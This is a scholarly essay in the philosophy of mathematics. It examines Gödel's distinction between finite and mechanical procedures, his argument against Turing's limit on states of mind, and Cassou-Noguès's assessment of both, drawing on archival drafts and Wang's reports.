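Turing said he aimed to define what is calculable "by finite means". Gödel therefore read "mechanical" where Turing had written "finite". For years this made no visible difference, because Gödel used the two words interchangeably. Even in the Gibbs Lecture he used "finite procedure" for the concept Turing had made precise.

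According to Cassou-Noguès, Gödel first separated "finite" from "mechanical" in 1964, in a postscript for the reprint of his 1934 lectures. Gödel accepts there that Turing machines capture finite procedures, but only if "finite procedure" means "mechanical procedure", which he says the concept of a formal system requires. He adds that the question of whether there are also finite procedures that are not mechanical "has nothing whatsoever to do with the adequacy of the definition".

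In a draft of that sentence, Gödel wrote that there may be non-mechanical procedures that Turing machines cannot replace, but he did not yet call them finite. Cassou-Noguès holds that Gödel had always believed in such procedures and that only the word "finite" was new in 1964. Gödel made a matching change to the *Dialectica* paper. In 1958 he had credited Turing with defining "computable" functions, and in the 1972 revision he wrote "mechanically computable".

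Gödel can, without contradiction, use Turing's definition to extend the incompleteness theorems to every formal system and still disagree with Turing. A formal system is a mechanical procedure for producing theorems, so the extension requires only that Turing machines capture mechanical procedures. Gödel objects to the further claim that they capture every procedure a finite mind can follow, but the incompleteness theorems do not depend on that claim.

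Webb and Sieg had already found that Gödel took Turing to be defining mechanical procedures, and Cassou-Noguès credits them. Webb had pointed to the condition in the postscript. Cassou-Noguès adds evidence from the archive, namely the machine in the 1933 draft and the note in which Gödel explains the contrast by the role of meaning. The drafts of the postscript also show that Gödel began to call non-mechanical procedures finite only late and hesitantly.

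If a Turing machine can carry out every procedure that ignores meaning, then any procedure that no Turing machine can carry out must depend on meaning. But a procedure that depends on meaning is not necessarily beyond Turing machines, because a machine may use only the shapes of symbols to reach a result that a person reaches by understanding them.

### What supports Gödel's version of the thesis

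Gödel changed what the thesis is about, so he needed an argument for the new version. Cassou-Noguès finds no detailed argument in Gödel's writings that a Turing machine can do whatever a person can do with symbols while ignoring their meaning. He finds only an appeal to intuition, which he considers fairly weak. Gödel told Hao Wang that the sharp concept of a mechanical procedure had been there all along, but that we had not perceived it clearly until Turing "brought us to the right perspective", as when we see an animal first far away and then nearby. Gödel thought that such concepts exist independently of us, and he treated the thesis much like an axiom of set theory, which we simply see to be true.

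The comparison also gives no way to detect a mistake, and one is easy to make here, because a procedure can ignore meaning and still be impossible for a Turing machine. Suppose an infinite table gives a "yes" or "no" for each formula. Looking up a formula requires only its shape, but the answers may be ones that no Turing machine can compute. Gödel's archive note excludes the table by allowing the machine only finitely many parts. This restriction does not follow from ignoring meaning, so it needs its own justification.

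On Sieg's account, Turing considered a person calculating who can recognise only a limited number of arrangements of symbols at a glance, and who can change only what they recognise. If the symbols also stand in a line, one can prove that a Turing machine can do the same calculation. Sieg proposes to state such restrictions as axioms and to prove that anything satisfying them reduces to a Turing machine. One would still have to judge whether the axioms are correct, but they are easier to assess than the thesis because they are more specific. The approach resembles what Gödel had recommended to Church in 1934.

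Gödel may have relied on Turing's arguments more than Cassou-Noguès allows. Sieg notes that in the 1964 postscript Gödel describes the equivalence between mechanical procedures and Turing machines as "shown", and refers in a footnote to the section where Turing argues for his definition. One argument in that section assumes that the person calculating has only finitely many relevant states of mind, the assumption Gödel attacked. In another, Turing replaces states of mind with a written note of instructions that lets the person stop work and resume later.

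According to *Intuition and Ingenuity*, the logician Solomon Feferman held that Gödel accepted Turing's argument from written instructions and rejected the one from states of mind. The philosopher Oron Shagrir held that Gödel approved of Turing's analysis of calculation but not of basing it on the limits of human cognition. *Intuition and Ingenuity* considers it artificial to divide Turing's arguments this way, because Turing presented them as versions of one another and Gödel did not single one out. The second reason is doubtful, because Gödel cites a particular page and names the assumption of finitely many states in the version of his criticism that he gave Wang.

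Cassou-Noguès's solution avoids this dispute because it distinguishes two theses rather than two arguments. It is also compatible with Gödel accepting a restricted form of Turing's main argument. Gödel could have agreed that a person who ignores meaning passes through only finitely many relevant states, while denying this of a mind that uses meaning. Turing's argument would then support Gödel's version of the thesis, which would not have to rest on intuition alone.

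## Gödel's argument against Turing, and what Cassou-Noguès finds missing in it

Gödel disagrees with Turing over one assumption about memory. His argument survives in two main versions, one that he wrote in the proofs for the 1972 revision of his *Dialectica* paper and one that Hao Wang printed in *From Mathematics to Philosophy* (1974). Cassou-Noguès works mostly from Wang's version because he finds it clearer.

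### States of mind that grow without bound

Turing considers a person calculating and assumes that only finitely many of the person's states of mind matter. If there were infinitely many, he argues, some would be "arbitrarily close" and the person would confuse them. These states serve as memory, because they make what the person does depend on what they have already done. For example, someone adding a column of figures who reads a 7 will write a different digit if they are carrying a 1. By limiting the states, Turing limits what the person can hold in mind, though not what they can write down.

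Gödel replied that the mind "in its use, is not static, but constantly developing". At each stage it has only finitely many possible states, but their number may grow without bound. His example is the series of ever stronger axioms of infinity in set theory, which assert that larger and larger infinite sets exist. Gödel held that each expresses a new insight. A strong enough axiom of this kind proves that the system without it is consistent, so it settles arithmetical questions that the system left open.

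Cassou-Noguès points out that the mind Gödel describes is finite at every moment and only its development has no limit, which corrects Webb's description of the argument as an appeal to an infinite mind. In one draft Gödel drew a comparison with eternal life, in which a person would have infinitely many distinct experiences and still be a finite human being. The comparison shows only that such a mind is conceivable, but that is enough for a reply to Turing. As Gödel pointed out in another draft, a mere logical possibility can show that an argument is inconclusive.

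The two versions differ a little. In the note dated 1972, Gödel wrote that we understand abstract terms more and more precisely and keep acquiring new ones. In the version he gave Wang, he also said that there may be systematic methods of speeding up this development and determining it uniquely, for example "by asking the right questions on the basis of a mechanical procedure". Sieg finds this remark enigmatic, and is convinced that the 1972 note is the later version.

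The date of the argument is disputed. Gödel's biographer John Dawson proposed December 1969, because the economist Oskar Morgenstern recorded a conversation with Gödel about it in his diary. Cassou-Noguès dates it about six years earlier. He found a sheet dated September to December 1963 on which Gödel had copied Turing's sentence about states of mind and surrounded it with arrows. The other half of the sheet has shorthand notes on theology as an exact science.

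The sheet proves only that Gödel had noticed the sentence. The comparison with eternal life is better evidence, since it comes from the drafts of the 1964 postscript and makes little sense without the argument. Morgenstern's diary is compatible with the earlier date, because Gödel could have told him in 1969 about an idea that was already years old. The earlier date would also explain why Gödel began in 1964 to call some non-mechanical procedures "finite", since at any point in such a procedure the mind has used only finitely many states.

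### Two premises about mind and brain

Gödel told Wang that Turing's argument becomes valid with two further assumptions, which he said were generally accepted:

1. The mind does not exist apart from matter.
2. The brain works in essentially the way a digital computer does.

Together these assumptions imply that the mind has no more states than the brain, and that the brain has only finitely many, however long it lasts. Gödel thought the second assumption very likely. He was practically certain of an alternative to it, that physical laws have a finite limit of precision in their observable consequences. He rejected the first assumption as "a prejudice of our time". He expected science to disprove it, perhaps by showing that there are too few nerve cells to perform the mind's observable operations.

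Counting nerve cells is unlikely to show this. A hundred cells that are each either active or inactive have more than 10³⁰ joint states, and a brain has tens of billions of cells. Nobody could observe more distinct thoughts in a lifetime than a brain has states.

It is also doubtful that Turing relied on the first assumption. Cassou-Noguès thinks Turing's materialism is evident because Turing discusses a physical counterpart of states of mind. But that counterpart is a written note of instructions, not a state of the brain. Turing's stated reason for the limit, that states too close together would be confused, could also apply to an immaterial mind. Gödel wrote of infinitely many "well distinguishable" states but did not explain what would keep them distinguishable. *Intuition and Ingenuity* traces the real disagreement to the role of symbols. Turing held that a person can always avoid more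 complicated states of mind by writing more symbols, whereas Gödel doubted that symbols could replace the understanding of an abstract concept.

### Whether Turing made the claim

Gödel thought Turing was arguing that mental procedures cannot go beyond mechanical ones. Sieg objects that Turing was analysing only calculation. Carrying out a fixed procedure should not expand anyone's understanding, so Turing was right to treat the mind as static while it calculates. Cassou-Noguès accepts the objection and concludes that Gödel's criticism does not apply to what Turing wrote.

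Turing's writings support Sieg. In the paper on computable numbers, Turing describes a number whose digits people might be able to calculate one after another, though not by a uniform process, since after enough digits they would need an essentially new method. In a 1939 paper, he divides mathematical reasoning into ingenuity and intuition. Ingenuity is skill in finding the steps of a proof, and in principle a machine can replace it by searching through all possible proofs. Intuition consists of spontaneous judgements that do not result from conscious reasoning.

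Turing also gave intuition a definite task in the 1939 paper. He studied chains of formal systems in which each system adds an axiom that the previous one could not prove. The chains continue past every finite stage, with ordinals numbering the later stages. Together, the systems prove every true statement of the same logical form as Gödel's sentence *G*. But to use them one must recognise which formulas stand for ordinals, and no machine can do this in every case. Turing left this step to intuition. Cassou-Noguès connects this use of intuition with the "oracle" in the same paper, a device attached to a machine. Turing says only that the oracle cannot itself be a machine.

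Cassou-Noguès still discusses Gödel's argument, because it contains a thesis that matters whether or not Turing denied it. The thesis is that a mind capable of unlimited development can carry out procedures that no Turing machine can.

### A machine nobody could program

Cassou-Noguès grants Gödel, for the sake of argument, a mind that passes through infinitely many states. One can see what such a mind might do, and what is still missing, by taking the halting problem as an example. Number all the pairs of a Turing machine and an input, and represent pair *n* by a row of *n* strokes. Now imagine a device like a Turing machine, but with infinitely many states *q*₀, *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on, and two instructions for each state:

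- In state *q*ₙ, if the square holds a stroke, move right and enter state *q*ₙ₊₁.
- In state *q*ₙ, if the square is blank, write the stored answer for pair *n*, "halts" or "never halts", and stop.

Given five strokes, the device starts in *q*₀, reaches the blank square in *q*₅ and writes the answer for pair 5. If the stored answers are correct, it solves the halting problem, which no Turing machine can do. It also fits Gödel's description of the mind, because each run uses finitely many states, but no fixed number is enough for all runs.

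Nobody could write its program, however, because the list of instructions is infinite. No mechanical rule could generate the list either, because a Turing machine could then apply the rule until it reached the instruction for pair *n*, and so solve the halting problem. Cassou-Noguès notes that only a god could program machines with infinitely many states and instructions, though such machines could calculate any function of whole numbers or write down every truth of elementary arithmetic.

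Having infinitely many states does not by itself give a device any extra power. If the stored answers are "even" and "odd" instead, the device still has infinitely many states, but a Turing machine with two states can do the same job. *Intuition and Ingenuity* reports a similar objection by Wang about the mind. The stages of the mind's development may follow one another in a computable way, in which case a single computer that kept modifying itself could match the mind at every stage. Gödel therefore needs the mind's states to grow in a way that no machine can reproduce, not just to grow in number.

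Gödel wanted a procedure that mathematicians could apply, so it is not enough to reply that the mind is a device with an infinite program, which it follows without knowing it. Cassou-Noguès compares this idea to Leibniz's "spiritual automaton", a mind whose thoughts unfold according to its own laws. In an archive note, Gödel required that the result of a well-defined procedure, and every intermediate stage, depend only on the initial elements. In a lecture of 1946 he had already suggested that one might extend set theory with new axioms until it settled every question expressible in it. His argument therefore still needs a set of rules that a mathematician can follow, starting from a given system, to obtain axioms that no Turing machine could list.

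The logician Stephen Kleene dismissed Gödel's idea as "pie in the sky". He insisted that an algorithm needs instructions that can be fixed in advance and communicated in full. *Intuition and Ingenuity* answers that Gödel accepted Turing's definition of an algorithm and was looking for something else. This is fair, but Kleene's demand still has some force, because it is hard to see how a procedure could be well defined if nobody could tell anyone else how to follow it.

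### Meaning, concepts and Husserl

Gödel's general answer was that the rules would use the meaning of symbols. He thought that we grasp meanings through an intuition of concepts, which he compared to sense perception. Cassou-Noguès (2009), in *Le continu et les intuitions mathématiques*, distinguishes three kinds of intuition in Gödel's writings:

- **Real intuition** is the kind humans actually have, and it extends only to small finite collections. It also gives us the geometrical picture of a line, in which points are limits between parts and do not add up to the line.
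- **Idealised intuition** gives sets. For every set, Gödel held, some possible mind could run through its members one by one. For an infinite set, this mind would have to live in a time that continues after infinitely many acts.
- **Abstract intuition** gives concepts. Gödel likened it to a sixth sense.

Gödel never set out this division himself. Cassou-Noguès reconstructs it, largely from remarks that Wang recorded, and admits that the main remark is not at all clear.

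The division helps explain why Gödel looked beyond sets for his procedure. His most specific candidate is the "concept of concept", which applies to itself because it is itself a concept. No mind could run through a collection that had to include itself, so the things that fall under this concept do not form a set. We can grasp the concept, if at all, only through abstract intuition. Gödel hoped that this concept, or a related concept of classes that can belong to themselves, might replace the concept of set as the basis of mathematics and yield new axioms indefinitely. In a draft he predicted that such an advance would compress "developments of whole centuries" into a few years. Cassou-Noguès infers from the drafts that Gödel was not thinking of chains of systems like Turing's.

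Gödel gave no axioms for the concept of concept, and self-application easily leads to contradiction. For example, the concept "concept that does not apply to itself" applies to itself if and only if it does not. This is one of the intensional paradoxes that Gödel still considered unsolved, so his candidate depends on a theory of concepts that he did not have.

In a lecture he drafted around 1961, Gödel suggested a way to reach a non-mechanical procedure. He proposed to clarify concepts by Husserl's method, in which we attend to our own acts when we use them. He expected this to reveal new axioms and held that a machine could not imitate the process. Cassou-Noguès uses the lecture to explain a difference between the two versions of the argument against Turing. In 1972 Gödel wrote that a non-mechanical procedure would require a better understanding of the basic concepts of mathematics, but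 in the version he gave Wang it required a better understanding of the mind. If we clarify concepts by reflecting on our own thinking, we come to understand both better.

In the 2009 article, Cassou-Noguès argues that Gödel had given up this use of reflection by the 1970s, but the evidence is thin. In a 1974 draft, Gödel wrote that if we had created mathematical objects out of nothing, we could learn all their properties by becoming conscious of our creative activity. Cassou-Noguès takes him to imply that we cannot learn them all this way. But reflection may still help us find axioms, just as attending to how we look at a thing can help us see it more clearly even if we did not make it. Gödel also told Wang that phenomenological investigations were "of fundamental importance" for the foundations of mathematics.

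### Whether intuition needs an organ

Gödel conjectured to Wang that we need a physical organ to handle abstract impressions, and that it must be closely related to the brain's language centre. He thought so because we have difficulty grasping mathematical objects without formulas or other sensory aids. This is strange if we perceive the objects directly. In a notebook he asked whether someone with a landscape in front of them needs to paint it to picture it. He explained the difficulty by saying that we handle abstract impressions poorly and compensate by linking them to sense impressions.

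The conjecture fits badly with the argument against Turing. Gödel thought that the brain is in effect a Turing machine. If abstract intuition can do no more than a part of the brain can compute, it is as incomplete as any other machine. Cassou-Noguès calls this a tension rather than a contradiction, because intuition might depend on an organ whose mechanism does not reflect everything that intuition does. He knows of no passage where Gödel proposes this solution. Gödel also described understanding as instantaneous, which raises another problem, since it is unclear how an experience without duration could depend on an organ that takes time to work.

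### Whether the rules must use meaning

Cassou-Noguès argues that even if we do have abstract intuition, appealing to meaning does not give Gödel the procedure he needs. A mathematician may choose each new axiom by understanding it, but a machine could still produce the same axioms by following rules about symbols. For example, a logical truth of the predicate calculus is defined by meaning, as a formula that is true under every interpretation of its symbols. The crank machine in Gödel's 1939 course nevertheless prints every such formula using only the shapes of the symbols.

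Cassou-Noguès also asks why the rules must use meaning. If the mind surpasses Turing machines because it can pass through infinitely many states, it might do so by following instructions that concern only symbols. These instructions could be ordinary French sentences specifying which formulas the mathematician should add as axioms at each stage.

Gödel excluded this because he held that a Turing machine can carry out every procedure that ignores meaning. But his criticism of Turing weakens one of the arguments he could have used for that thesis. If a person's memory can grow without limit, Gödel needs to explain why the memory of someone who manipulates symbols without understanding them could not do the same. Cassou-Noguès observes that Gödel did not replace the argument he attacked.

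Cassou-Noguès therefore judges that the argument adds almost nothing to the belief in non-mechanical procedures that Gödel already held in 1946. It challenges a reason for thinking such procedures impossible, but it doesn't describe one. Gödel probably never claimed that he could describe one. He conceded in the 1972 version that mathematicians do not yet understand the formation of new axioms of infinity well enough for it to count as a well-defined procedure. In a draft of the 1964 postscript he wrote that a non-mechanical procedure was "certainly not within reach" until mathematicians understood the abstract ideas of their subject far better.
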